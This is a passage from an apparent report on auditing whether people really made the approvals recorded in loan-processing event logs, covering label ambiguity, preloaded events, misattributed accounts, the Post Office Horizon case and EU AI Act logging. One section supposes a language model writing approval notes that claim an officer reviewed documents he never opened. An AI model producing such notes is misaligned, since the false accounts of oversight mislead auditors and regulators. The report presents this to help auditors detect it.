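Their example of a homonym is software that logs the same event when a clinician opens a form, whether to record a patient's vital signs or to look up earlier readings. The lender's "File opened" could have this fault too, because an officer might open a file to review the application or only to attach a missing payslip.

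### Six meanings of "Approved"

At the lender, "Approved" could cover at least six different things:

| Meaning | What happened | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Considered decision | An officer read the file and chose to approve | An earlier "File opened", and a screen that also offered refusal |
| Acknowledgement | An officer confirmed having seen the model's decision | A screen with only an "OK" button |
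| Status change | Someone corrected a phone number, and the system saved the whole form again | A second "Approved" after the payment |
| Delegate's sign-off | A colleague decided for an officer on leave | Leave records and a list of delegates |
| Approval by rule | The software approved a small loan with a high score | A time within seconds of the score |
| Approval by expiry | The software approved a loan that nobody had dealt with for 72 hours | A time exactly 72 hours after the score |

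An acknowledgement is not a real approval, even if the officer read the whole file, because the officer could not have refused the loan. A delegate's sign-off can be as real an approval as the officer's own. Which account the log records for it is a separate problem.

The status change comes from a fault that Andrews and colleagues describe, in which a system re-records every value on a form when the user changes only one. The fault can also produce a false open time. An analyst who uses the last "File opened" and the last "Approved" in a case may be measuring how long a clerk took to correct the phone number.

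### One thousand approvals

Suppose the lender's log covers 1,000 loans with one "Approved" event each, and that it records every file opening:

| Who or what approved | Approvals | File opened | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| A rule | 250 | 0 | 0% |
| Expiry of the deadline | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| All "Approved" events | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

An auditor who counts every "Approved" as a person's decision will report that people approved all 1,000 loans, when they approved only 60% of them. The auditor will have missed 400 hollow approvals.

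If the auditor then measures how often the approver opened the file, the result is 54%, which makes it look as if the officers skipped almost half the files. They actually opened 90% of the files they approved. The ambiguous label makes the lender's human oversight look better than it was and the officers' work look worse.

As long as officers open only the files they approve, the two errors are connected:

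share of loans approved by officers × share of those with an opened file = share of all loans with an opened file

0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

The 54% doesn't depend on what "Approved" means, because the auditor can count it without knowing who approved each loan. If the lender says that officers approved every loan, it has to accept that they opened only 54% of the files, and if it says that they always open the file, it has to accept that they approved only 54% of the loans. It might truthfully report a 90% file-opening rate to one audience and, by counting labels, 100% human approval to another, but the two figures can't both be true of the same 1,000 loans.

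The pooled figure is also a poor guide to change over time. Suppose that next year the rule handles more of the small loans, so officers approve only 400 out of 1,000 and open the files for 380 of those 400, or 95%. The share of all loans with an opened file drops from 54% to 38%, even though the officers became more careful.

### Separating the approvals by time

The auditor should first ask whether the loan system stores a reason code or a rule number next to the label, because the person who extracted the log may have left that column out.

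Without such a column, the time between the score and the approval may be enough to tell the kinds of approval apart. Suppose 250 of the approvals came within two seconds of the score, 150 came exactly 72 hours after it, and the other 600 took from three minutes to two days. No officer could respond to 250 scores within two seconds each, and officers would not approve 150 applications at exactly 72 hours, to the second. To confirm that the system made the 72-hour approvals, the auditor can leave a test application untouched for that long and check what the system records.

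The groups are less distinct if a nightly job approves the expired applications, because the gaps would then range from 72 to 96 hours and could overlap with those of slow officers. The auditor would have to look for approvals recorded at the job's usual clock time instead, as with other scheduled writes.

### Splitting a label by its context

Researchers have also tried to split ambiguous labels automatically. Lu, Fahland and colleagues (2016), in *Handling Duplicated Tasks in Process Discovery by Refining Event Labels*, give the example of a process with one payment at the start and another at the end. If both have the label "payment", discovery software draws a single payment step with a loop around it. Their method gives the two payments different labels before discovery begins:

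1. An expert names the doubtful labels, or the software finds them by looking for a part of the discovered model that allows its steps in any order and any number.
2. The software compares the cases in pairs and matches events that have the same label, similar neighbours and similar distances from other matched events.
3. If two cases differ by more than a set threshold, their doubtful events get different labels.
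4. If a label occurs more than once in similar cases, the software decides whether this is a loop or a separate step. It assumes that repetitions in a loop become rarer each time, so a second group of events gets its own label only if it is nearly as large as the largest group.

The last step could miss the lender's status changes because, by default, a later group needs to be at least 60% of the size of the largest. If 500 similar cases have an "Approved" before the payment and 100 of them have another afterwards, the second group is 20% of the size of the first, so the software would treat the 100 corrected phone numbers as repeated approvals.

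To test the method, Lu and colleagues generated logs of 1,000 cases each from 600 artificial process models. In each model, four steps outside any loop shared one label. With default settings, splitting the label made the discovered model more precise (it allowed less behaviour absent from the log) for 42% of the logs with one discovery algorithm and 28% with another.

The better of the two algorithms reached 87% when the researchers told the software which label was ambiguous and let it try different settings until it found an improvement. In a separate test where two steps shared a label and one of them was inside a loop, the figure was 61%.

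A model can become more precise even if some events receive the wrong label. Of the 420 improvements with default settings, only 67 (16%) produced a model with exactly the same behaviour as the original. A clearer diagram may be enough for an analyst, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular "Approved" meant needs the individual labels to be right.

The researchers also tried the method on 1,039 cases from Maastricht University Medical Center, in a log with only five labels. The default settings failed, so they split the "surgery" label and then split "consultation" twice. The new model distinguished first from second surgeries and put the first an average of 59 days after the last test or consultation. A hospital expert had said it should happen within two months. This agreement is encouraging, but the expert described how the process should run, and the comparison did not use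 records of which surgery each patient had.

Splitting by the order of steps would fail on the lender's 1,000 approvals, and in a way that hides the most suspicious ones. If the log contains only the four labels from Cases A and B, there are two possible sequences here, one with a file opening (540 cases) and one without (460). At best, the software would split the label at that point. The 60 loans that officers approved without opening the file would end up with the 400 that no officer approved:

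| | True figure | After splitting by order |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals by officers | 600 | 540 |
| Officers' approvals with an opened file | 540 | 540 |
| Share opened | 90% | 100% |

If the software used file openings to decide which approvals were the officers', the officers would appear to have opened every file they approved. Separating the approvals by the time elapsed since the score avoids this circularity, because that time does not depend on whether anyone opened the file.

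*Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), which studies data from smart homes and other sources, notes that Lu and colleagues use only the order of events. It describes label refinements that analysts can explain using other data in the log. This helps in an audit, because an officer can check and dispute a label such as "approved exactly 72 hours after the score" but would find it hard to dispute a similarity threshold. The work also advises against numbering repeated events, as in "Approved 1" and "Approved 2", because this creates many labels and obscures loops when a step can repeat many times.

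Sadeghianasl and colleagues mention a later method by van Zelst and colleagues that also uses process context to repair homonymous labels. Any such method will confuse the 60 unopened approvals with the automatic ones if the context it uses is the same for both.

### Merging labels that mean the same

To repair the other three label faults, an analyst does the opposite and merges labels that mean the same step. Some variants are easy to find by comparing spellings. "Aproved" is one letter away from "Approved", and an analyst can safely merge the two.

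But suppose the loan system uses "Approved M" for manual approvals and "Approved A" for automatic ones. These labels also differ by one letter, so a tool that merges labels by spelling alone could create the homonym that the system's designers had avoided. Cleaning polluted labels carries the same risk. Removing the application number from "Approved 4411" does no harm, but removing the code from "Approved R12" deletes the only sign that rule 12 made the decision.

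Synonyms such as "Approved" and "Signed off" are spelled too differently to be matched by spelling, so *A contextual approach to detecting synonymous and polluted activity labels* (2019) uses the context in which labels occur. *A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* (2021) says that many earlier methods have difficulty with rare labels and proposes a way to find redundant labels, including rare ones, without expert knowledge of the process.

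Doing without experts has both benefits and drawbacks for an audit of approvals. Two labels can occur between the same steps in the process and still differ in whether a person made the decision. A rare label may also be the most informative one in the log. If "Approved, override" occurs five times in 1,000 cases, those five events may be the only ones in which an officer approved a loan against the model's recommendation. Merging them into "Approved" would remove evidence that officers sometimes disagree with the model.

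*A Multi-View Framework to Detect Redundant Activity Labels* describes another approach, a game in which many experts earn badges for finding and repairing redundant labels. Staff who use the loan system every day would probably know what "A" and "M" stand for, so their answers are more useful here than a measure of similarity. Whichever method the auditor uses, keeping the original label in a separate column lets them undo a wrong merge.

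### Ambiguity added during extraction

Sometimes the loan system distinguishes the approvals, and the ambiguity arises later, when the source data is converted into an event log. Andrews and colleagues call the person who does this the data curator. This person is usually a database administrator and rarely the analyst.

At the lender, the curator might have to reduce 40 status codes to a handful of readable labels. Mapping "approved by officer", "approved by rule" and "no response, approved" to "Approved" simplifies the process model, but the auditor can no longer separate the 600 from the 400. The remedy is to ask for the table that maps codes to labels, without assuming that somebody has already checked it. Andrews and colleagues cite a review of 152 process mining case studies, which found that only a small minority dealt with data quality in an informed way.

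When software groups events, it has the same effect if the groups are too broad. *IoT Miner* (Brzychczy, Jessen and colleagues, 2025) builds an event log from the engine sensors of a loading machine in an underground mine. The software groups similar readings, and the language model GPT-4 names each group. The researchers warn that very fine groups capture noise, while very coarse ones lose distinctions between activities. If a lender applied the method to clicks and database updates, a coarse group could combine an officer's decision with an automatic status change.

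Of the three prompts tested, those with more context produced more accurate and consistent labels. Two of the prompts included an instruction to avoid ambiguous names, such as those containing "or". Banning "or" makes a name clearer but does not make the group any less mixed. In an audit, "Approved or acknowledged" would be a useful name for a mixed group because it shows the reader that the group is mixed.

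Brzychczy and colleagues also give partial credit for names close in meaning to the correct one. This is reasonable for a mining machine, where "hauling" and "transporting rock" are equally good names. But "Approved by officer" and "Approved by rule" are close in wording and general meaning, so a labelling tool could confuse the two and still score well on such a measure.

### Decisions that an organization labels as automated

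A lender could avoid much of this work by adding a column in which it declares whether each approval was automated. The column is only as clear as its definition, and for the 1,000 approvals at least three definitions are plausible:

| An approval is automated if ... | Automated approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| no person clicked "Approve" | 400 | 40% |
| no person examined the case | At least 460 | At least 46% |
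| a model recommended the outcome | 1,000 | 100% |

The first is the easiest to record, because the software can fill in the column automatically. The second is closer to the UK GDPR's idea of a solely automated decision, but it requires someone to judge each of the officers' approvals. The 460 are the 400 automatic approvals plus the 60 in which the officer did not open the file, assuming the officers had not examined those applications elsewhere. The number rises by one for each file an officer opened and approved without reading, as in Case B. The third applies to every loan if the scoring model always issues a recommendation.

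An organization that faces extra legal duties for automated decisions has a reason to prefer the first definition, while one that wants to advertise its technology might choose the third. Two lenders that declare 40% and 100% may be running identical processes. The auditor can find out which definition a lender uses by checking the column for a few loans whose history is known from other records, including one that an officer approved without opening the file.

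## Records written by the automated system

If a rule approves a loan and the log gives the resource as "Approval rule", an auditor can see that no officer took part. That is no longer possible if the log names the wrong actor, or contains an event that looks like a person's act but isn't one. The lender's log could go wrong in this way in four forms:

| What happens | Example at the lender | What an auditor might wrongly conclude |
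|---|---|---|
| Software acts under a person's account | A script approves loans overnight with an officer's login | The officer decided those loans |
| The log gives a system account for a person's act | The payment system lists every approval under the loan system's account | Software decided those loans |
| Software adds events as by-products | The system logs "File opened" when it preloads a file | The officer opened the file at that time |
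| Software describes conduct in text | A program adds "Officer checked income" to every approval | The officer checked the income |

### Preloaded files

Some software loads a file before anyone asks for it, so that the user doesn't have to wait. Suppose the lender's system does this one second after each score and logs it as "File opened", under the account of the officer who will receive the case. When the officer later clicks on the file, it is already loaded and the system logs nothing more. Case B, in which the officer approved the loan three seconds after opening the file, now looks like this:

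| Case | Activity label | Timestamp | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Score issued | 10:02:00 | Scoring model |
| B | File opened | 10:02:01 | Loan officer |
| B | Approved | 10:20:03 | Loan officer |
| B | Funds released | 10:21:00 | Payment system |

The open time is 18 minutes 2 seconds, and the hollow approval looks careful. The same fault affects Case A, which the officer reviewed properly, and Case D, in which the officer approved the loan from the work list without opening the file:

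| Case | Actual time from opening to approval | Open time with preloading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 seconds | 939 seconds |
| B | 3 seconds | 1,082 seconds |
| D | The officer never opened the file | 1,079 seconds |

Both hollow approvals now appear to have had longer reviews than the genuine one. These open times include the wait before the review, as did the first figures on Utah's search warrants. A check that every approval follows an opening would also pass all three cases, including the one where nobody opened the file.

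The 40 or so files that are "open" at once might lead an analyst to share out the time between them. Bose and van der Aalst, in *Process Mining Applied to the BPI Challenge 2012*, use a method of this kind on the 2012 loan log, in which one employee spent 128 of 594 working hours on more than one application at a time. They divide each stretch of time equally among the activities under way:

execution time = Σ (length of interval / number of activities under way)

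If Cases A and B were the only files open at the lender, they would share the 939 seconds until the officer approved A, and B would then be open alone for another 143 seconds. The method would assign 469.5 seconds to A and 612.5 to B. B still gets more time because the calculation assumes that the officer started work on both files at 10:02:01.

An auditor can easily detect preloading from the gap between the score and the opening. In the original log, this gap was 190 seconds for Case A and 1,080 seconds for Case B. A gap of exactly one second in thousands of cases suggests that a program opened the files, as do openings at three in the morning. To confirm this, the auditor can have the model score a test application and check whether "File opened" appears in the log even though nobody opened the file.

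If the system also logs the officer's own openings, removing the preloads restores the correct open time of 3 seconds. Removing only the events that fit the one-second pattern is safer than using the last opening before each approval, which may be a brief reopening after the real review. If the system logs only the preloads, the auditor should treat the opening times as missing.

### One act, several events

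Preloading is an example of Collateral Events, one of the patterns in *Event Log Imperfection Patterns*. These by-products can also make an officer look too busy. If one click at the lender produces three events, 40 approvals produce 120 rows under the officer's name. An auditor who counted each row as a separate decision would calculate that the officer had at most 4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, when the correct limit is 12.

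Analysts often merge by-products. In *Stairway to value*, Rodrigues, Almeida and colleagues (2017) studied a later log from the same Dutch lender, covering applications from 2016. They grouped activities that took place less than two minutes apart and were usually performed by the same user. One group combines the refusal of an application with the refusal of the loan offer, which is reasonable because both record the same decision. The largest group contains seven activities, from completing the application to sending the offer.

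The two-minute rule simplifies a process diagram, but it would be a poor way to prepare a log for an audit of approvals. If most of the lender's approvals were as quick as Case B, "File opened" and "Approved" would usually be seconds apart and under the same account. The rule would merge them into one step, removing the open time from the log where hasty approvals were most common. Before merging by-products, an auditor should therefore confirm in a test system that one click produces them all.

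### Approvals under an officer's account

Software can act under a person's account without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the loan system has a setting that approves every application with a score above 700, and an officer switches it on one Monday. On Thursday the system approves 100 loans and records each as "Approved" under the officer's account. The officer decides another 40 applications by hand that day.

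The officer may well be responsible for the setting, but none of the 100 approvals is genuine. The officer acted only once, three days earlier, before the applications had scores.

Mixing the two kinds of approval also distorts the capacity calculation. The highest possible average for that Thursday is 28,800 / 140, or about 206 seconds per approval. This is too low for the 40 manual approvals, on which the officer could have averaged up to 12 minutes each, and too high for the other 100, which took none of the officer's time.

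An extra column recording whether the permission came from a click in that case or from a setting would solve the problem. For a setting, the log should also record who switched it on and when. Without such a column, the auditor can ask for the history of settings changes and check whether an officer's approvals rose sharply after one of them.

This distinction matters more when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, work through an officer's login. An agent might ask before each approval, and the officer might click "Allow" every time. Each click would be a human act, though the officer might have given the request little thought. If the officer instead chose "Always allow" on the first day, later approvals would involve no click. An auditor cannot tell these two situations apart if the log records "Permission granted" in both.

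Approvals recorded during the officer's leave, at exactly regular intervals, or from two computers at once suggest that software or another person was using the officer's account. But software that runs only while the officer is logged in will record approvals during the officer's usual hours, so a normal working pattern is weak evidence that the officer made each decision.

A published log may not show whether a person or an automated system performed an action. Eindhoven University of Technology's *BPI Challenge 2018* (2018) contains over 2.5 million events from 43,809 applications. According to its description, the log may mark batch processing explicitly, or the processing may be apparent only because one user performs many actions at about the same time. An officer who processed many applications with a single click would leave this second pattern too.

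### The reversal at Lepton

Misattribution of this kind had legal consequences at the British Post Office. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to account for any shortfall shown by Horizon, the branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office prosecuted many of them, using Horizon data as evidence.

On 4 October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 telephone bill from an £80.00 cash withdrawal and received £3.91 in change. Horizon also recorded a reversal of the bill payment, which left the branch's accounts £76.09 out. The branch made up the difference when the Post Office told it to, but the postmaster denied reversing anything. He hired a forensic accountant because he felt his reputation was at stake.

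Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office, investigated the case in *Horizon data Lepton SPSO 191320* (2013). Credence, the system that Post Office staff used to look up transactions, listed the reversal under the postmaster's user ID at 10:37, with a code for an "existing reversal". That code normally means that someone has entered the number of the earlier transaction to cancel it, so the postmaster seemed to have made the reversal deliberately.

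Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, said instead that Horizon had generated the reversal while recovering from a failed session, and that the clerk had not asked for it. The standard extract that Fujitsu supplied for investigations, known as an ARQ, did not make this clear, although the underlying logs could show it. A separate file of system events recorded the session's recovery with the same timestamp as the reversal. An investigator who had only the transactions would have had no reason to look for that file.

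The draft contains another sign of how hard these records were to read. Its summary puts the bill payment at 10:42, five minutes after its reversal, without explaining the order.

Rose believed Horizon had behaved as it should, and she didn't expect the same situation to cause large losses. She was concerned that the Post Office used the basic ARQ extracts in court, and that without the right additional reports "we would not be giving a true picture". She suggested a separate code for system reversals and recommended that both Credence and the Fujitsu data identify them clearly. Jenkins proposed an extra column in the ARQ report.

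*The Post Office Group Litigation, Advice on the Common Issues Judgment*, legal advice to the Post Office from 2019, lists a fault record from August 2011 about a missing reversal indicator in ARQ data. The record's title shows that someone had noticed, over a year before the reversal at Lepton, that these extracts could omit information about reversals, but it doesn't establish that the fault was the same.

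Alan Bates and other claimants later sued the Post Office. According to the judgment on Horizon itself, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), they argued that the system was unreliable and had caused unexplained shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office replied that Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to be the cause, and its counterclaims included damages for fraud. Mr Justice Fraser ruled largely for the claimants on 16 December 2019. He set out the technical details separately, in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019).

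The Lepton reversal is only a small part of that history, and most of the litigation concerned shortfalls with other causes, but it closely resembles a false record of an approval. The record had a real user ID, a precise time and a code with a defined meaning, but it described something the postmaster had not done. The error made the postmaster look responsible for a loss. Similarly, software at the lender that resubmitted an approval after a network failure could make an officer look responsible for a decision, or make it look as though an officer had reviewed a case twice.

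### Three loans approved by resource 112

It is unclear whether the 2012 loan log attributes people's decisions to software. Bose and van der Aalst found that nine resources had approved loans and that one of them, resource 112, was probably a program. It was active at all hours and on every day in the log. Molka and colleagues found that many cancellations came exactly 31 days after the application, all performed by resource 112, which suggests an automatic deadline.

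Resource 112 decided many of the 13,087 cases, but it approved only three:

| Final outcome | All cases | Cases decided by resource 112 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2,246 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Cancelled | 2,807 | 1,004 | 36% |
| Declined | 7,635 | 3,429 | 45% |

Bose and van der Aalst found the three approvals interesting from an auditing point of view and recommended investigating them. A short version of their report lists loan approvals by an automated resource among the outliers. A year later, Bose, Mans and van der Aalst used the three approvals to illustrate one of their 27 classes of defect, and described them as probably incorrect data.

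People approved 2,243 of the loans, so someone who wants an accurate model of the usual process could reasonably guess that the three exceptions are recording errors. An employee might have made the decision in one system while another system recorded it under its own account. This often happens when two systems communicate through a single technical account, because the receiving system does not receive the identity of the person who clicked.

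But the program may really have approved the loans. If it did, the log is correct, and the three rows are evidence that software could lend money without anyone's sign-off. Anyone who concludes that the data must be wrong because only people approve loans is assuming what an auditor would want to check.

Cleaning the log could therefore remove the finding in several ways:

| What the analyst does | What the cleaned log shows |
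|---|---|
| Deletes the three cases | People approved all 2,243 remaining loans |
| Replaces 112 with the most frequent approver | People approved all 2,246 loans |
| Leaves the resource blank | People approved 2,243 loans, and three have no known approver |
| Keeps 112 and adds a flag | People approved 2,243 loans, and three need an explanation |

The second option is the worst because it creates evidence against a real employee. Resource 10138, the most frequent approver in the log, approved 681 loans, and this option would attribute three more to that employee, who may never have seen them. Only the last option preserves what the system recorded.

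An auditor investigating the three loans could look at what happened just before each approval. If an employee was working on the application a minute earlier, the log may have recorded the employee's decision under the wrong account. An approval at two in the morning, with no human activity around that time, would suggest that software made it. The bank could also check whether resource 112 had permission to approve loans. If it did, the problem is larger than three cases, since nothing would have stopped it from approving more.

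The 3,429 refusals attracted less suspicion because they fit the design of the process, in which applications go through automatic checks first and the lender can decline those that fail. But they matter more than the three approvals for determining whether a person examined each decision. They make up 45% of all refusals, and if resource 112 is a program, no person made the final decision in any of them. A method that looks for rare events will miss these refusals because they are a routine part of the process.

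### Blank names and marked accounts

Bose and van der Aalst also found 18,009 events in the 2012 log with no resource recorded. These are 6.9% of the events, but they are spread over 3,528 applications, or 27% of the total. A blank may mean that a program acted or that the system failed to record a person, so an auditor can't assume that these events were automatic.

The auditor should separately count the approvals with no recorded name. If 930 of the lender's 1,000 approvals had an officer's name and 70 had none, people would have approved between 93% and 100% of the loans, assuming the 930 names were right.

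The Dutch lender had installed a new workflow system by the time it released its second log, but outsiders still had to work out which users were programs. According to the contest page, *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017* (2017), the log has 149 originators, which are "employees or systems of the company". The page describes the log as recording the employee who caused each event and mentions no field that separates employees from systems.

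Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that User 1 was the only automated resource. User 1 had far more events than any other user and was the only one linked to "A_Submitted", which the website generates when a customer applies. This is good evidence that User 1 is a program, but weaker evidence that it is the only one. A program that handled a few hundred cases a year, or one that used an employee's account, would not stand out by volume.

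*BPI Challenge 2019* is a contest log of purchase orders at a large paint and coatings company, with 251,734 cases. User names distinguish the 607 human users from the 20 batch users, which are automated processes. An empty user field or "NONE" means that the source system recorded no user. An analyst can therefore separate people, programs and blanks without guessing from working hours.

The distinction matters in this process because a person or a program can perform the same step. If an invoice arrives before the goods, the company blocks it until delivery, and then a user or a scheduled batch process can release it. An auditor can use the marked names to compare the two. The names identify only the account, though, so a script that runs under an employee's login would still count as one of the 607 humans.

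The 2019 log leaves out the approval workflow for purchase orders and invoices, according to ICPM (2019), the process mining conference that hosted the contest. An auditor therefore can't use the log to find out who approved the purchases, even though it clearly marks automated users.

### Notes that software writes

Some systems record a decision in sentences as well as in table rows. If the lender wants a reason for every approval, it might have a language model draft one when the officer clicks "Approve". In Case B, where the officer read neither the payslips nor the credit report, the model might write "Officer reviewed payslips and credit report. Income confirmed."

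A model given the application, the score and the fact that the officer approved can produce the kind of note that usually accompanies an approval, even if nobody intended the note to mislead. The model has no information about what the officer read. The log would then contain a written reason for every acceptance. Written reasons are normally useful evidence, but these would show no more about the officer's review than the click that recorded the approval.

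To check whether the system's notes reflect what officers did, an auditor can approve a test application without opening any documents. If the system still writes that the officer reviewed the payslips, the same sentence in other cases is not evidence of a review. Several test cases are better than one because a language model may word its notes differently each time.

The next step is to split real notes into separate claims and look for the event each claim should have produced. Reviewing payslips, for example, should produce a request to the document archive. Suppose 200 notes mention a payslip review and the archive has matching requests for 130 of them. The other 70 claims, or 35%, lack support. Some may still be true, because the archive might not record every request or the officer might have read a paper copy.

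A system's account of its own work also needs checking against records written by other programs. If the scoring model's report lists a comparison of the applicant's address with an official register, those records should include a query to that register at about the time of the comparison. If they don't, the system may have used a stored copy, or the statement may be false. An investigator can't tell which from the report alone, however detailed it is. Comparing the report with another entry written by the same program isn't enough either, since both could repeat the same error.

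Knowing who wrote which words also helps the auditor. If the system saves the model's draft and the officer's final version separately, a corrected income figure or an added doubt suggests that the officer read the note and knew something about the case. An unchanged draft is ambiguous, because a careful officer may have found nothing to correct. If the system keeps only the final text under the officer's name, the auditor can't distinguish the officer's reasoning from the model's.

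### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect financial fraud. The Act would therefore cover the lender's scoring model if the lender used it in the EU.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

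Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the organization using the system to monitor how it works. For most systems, the article doesn't list the events or fields the log must contain.

Article 14 separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

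Neither set of duties expressly requires a record of what the overseer examined in each case. The lender could train its officers, give them the power to refuse, keep automatic logs, and still have no record of whether an officer read a particular file. The log in the preloaded version of Case B would also be an automatic record, but no one could tell from it whether the officer's three seconds amounted to effective oversight.

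The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes using a face recognition system to find a person in a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result. With some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

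Even with these fields, a log can record an approval that involved little or no checking. The fields would show that two named people confirmed a match, but not how long either of them looked at the images or whether the second copied the first. The start and end times refer to the use of the system, so an auditor should not read them as the time the two people spent verifying the match.

Providers and users of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. In sectors that don't require a longer period, an organization that kept logs only for the minimum could have deleted them by the time a person challenged a decision eight months after it was made.

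## Which defects hide hollow approvals and which cast doubt on genuine ones

Defects that add evidence of work to a log tend to hide hollow approvals. For example, if the software opens a file automatically, a hasty approval can pass for a careful one. Defects that remove evidence tend to cast doubt on genuine approvals, because a careful officer can seem never to have looked at a file if the log is missing the opening. Some defects can do either, depending on which event they affect and what the auditor measures.

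The table applies this to the lender and assumes the auditor accepts the log as written. The confidence column shows how certain the judgement about direction is, not how common the defect is.

| Defect | Measure it corrupts | Usual direction | How easily noticed | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date without a time | Order of approval and payment | Both | Easily, from blank or midnight times | High | Experiments on the order of steps |
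| Wrong clock or misread date | Order of approval and payment | Both | With difficulty, unless times conflict | High | Reasoning |
| Back-dated approval | Order of approval and payment | Missed hollow approval | With difficulty, unless the system stores the time of entry | Medium | Reasoning |
| Batch entry, files opened earlier | Open time | Missed hollow approval | Easily, from identical times | High | Reasoning |
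| Late entry, files opened only to record the decision | Open time | False alarm | With difficulty, if the work was on paper | High | Reasoning |
| Missing "File opened" | Whether the officer opened the file | False alarm | The gap easily, its cause with difficulty | High | Experiment on skipped and unrecorded steps |
| One label for several kinds of approval | Number of human approvals, share of files opened | Both | With difficulty | High | Reasoning |
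| Several labels for one step | Number of approvals | False alarm | Easily | High | Reasoning |
| Automatic file openings | Open time | Missed hollow approval | Easily, from a fixed gap after the score | High | Reasoning |
| Software approving under an officer's account | Who approved | Missed hollow approval | With difficulty | Medium | Reasoning |
| System account on a person's approval | Who approved | False alarm | Easily, if the account is a known program's | Medium | Reasoning |
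| Reasons written by software | Written reasons | Missed hollow approval | With difficulty, without a test case | Medium | Reasoning |

Only two rows have experimental support, and those experiments did not count missed hollow approvals or false alarms. Confidence is high where the direction of a defect's effect follows from how the measure works, and lower where it depends on circumstances. For example, software that approves loans under an officer's account usually hides hollow approvals, but it can also make the officer's own careful approvals look rushed.

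No published study appears to rank defects by whether they hide hollow approvals or cast doubt on genuine ones. The closest is *Bridging the Gap*, a survey that analyzed 202 responses from process mining researchers and practitioners in early 2023. Respondents rated the importance of 22 data problems and reported how often they met each one. Practitioners rated missing, incorrect and imprecise activity names as less important than researchers did. Importance ratings differed significantly between roles for five of the 22 problems, though about one would be expected by chance. The ratings also concern process mining in general, so an auditor can't learn from them which problems make a review look more thorough than it was.

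The available tools detect some of these defects better than others. Fischer and colleagues measure timestamp defects, and *A contextual approach to detecting synonymous and polluted activity labels* reports promising results for frequent labels in logs from two hospitals and an insurance company. Neither tool is designed to check whether an event under an officer's name came from the officer. An auditor who relied on them would be more likely to find split labels, which cause false alarms, than approvals that software made under an officer's account.

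### Experiments with planted defects

Researchers can measure the effect of a defect by planting it in a log whose true history they know. In *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025) simulated a parcel delivery service to produce 12 logs, each covering two packages. Six logs each contained one recording error, such as a missing event, and the other six each contained one real departure from the expected process, such as a courier skipping a step. They then ran three conformance checking methods on every log.

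The methods flagged unrecorded steps and skipped steps in the same way, as required steps with no matching event. In one log, an employee loaded a package into a van but the system did not record the loading. In another, the courier did not ring the doorbell. This supports the judgement in the table that missing file openings cause false alarms.

A recording error can also make a correct event look wrong. In a third log, the system had recorded a home delivery order as a depot delivery order. All three methods kept the wrong order type and treated the courier's ring as the mistake. At the lender, a loan recorded as the wrong type could similarly make a proper income check look out of place.

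Coarse timestamps had the opposite effect. When the log did not show whether a delivery to a depot came before or after the collection, none of the methods reported a deviation. The experiment used only two packages per log, so it shows that these errors can happen but not how often.

Pegoraro and colleagues added increasing shares of uncertain timestamps, uncertain labels and doubtful events to synthetic logs, first separately and then together. The gap between best-case and worst-case conformance widened as uncertainty increased. Uncertain timestamps improved the best case only if the planted deviations were swapped events. For the lender, this means an unclear timestamp could hide the fact that an approval came after the payment, but not that it never took place. Uncertain labels made the worst case worse and left the best case almost unchanged.

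Small changes to a log can greatly change the process models discovered from it. *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* made two copies of the 2012 loan log with the same cases, events and timestamps, differing only in the arbitrary order of events that shared a timestamp. Treating those events as unordered made the discovered models depend less on that order, but the models also allowed more behaviour. The paper attributes this extra behaviour to uncertainty already in the data.

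*Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) examines activities that can occur at any point in a process, which it calls chaotic. In its example of six traces, including a chaotic activity turns a simple, accurate model into a much poorer one. Many discovery algorithms rely on which step directly follows which, and a chaotic activity interrupts those sequences. At the lender, an automatic "Status changed" event could come between "File opened" and "Approved" in many cases. This would make the process diagram worse but would not change the open time.

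Defects affect predictions in yet another way. In *On the Impact of Low-Quality Activity Labels in Predictive Process Monitoring*, Comuzzi, Kim and colleagues (2024) inserted label faults into two real and two simulated logs. They altered between 10% and 50% of the events, using one kind of fault at a time, and made eight random versions of each combination. They then trained neural networks on the faulty logs and tested them on clean cases.

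Predictions of the next step became steadily worse as the share of faulty events rose, while predictions of a case's outcome suffered less. The damage depended mainly on how many new labels a fault created. In a simulated credit log, attaching random text to half the events raised the number of labels from 12 to 25,676. Homonyms, which give different steps the same label, raised it only to 16 and did little harm.

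Comuzzi and colleagues suggest fixing random typing errors before homonyms. That order makes sense for prediction, but an audit of approvals should reverse it. An auditor would easily notice 25,676 labels in a process with 12 steps, but a single label that covers both officers' and automatic approvals looks normal.

The researchers also had a log from an Italian court in which some labels had become polluted in actual use. Predictions of a case's remaining time were off by an average of 212 days with clean labels and 269 with the polluted ones. Only 68 of the 1,141 labels had polluted versions, so the number of affected labels can be a poor guide to the damage.

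### The error rates of a simple test

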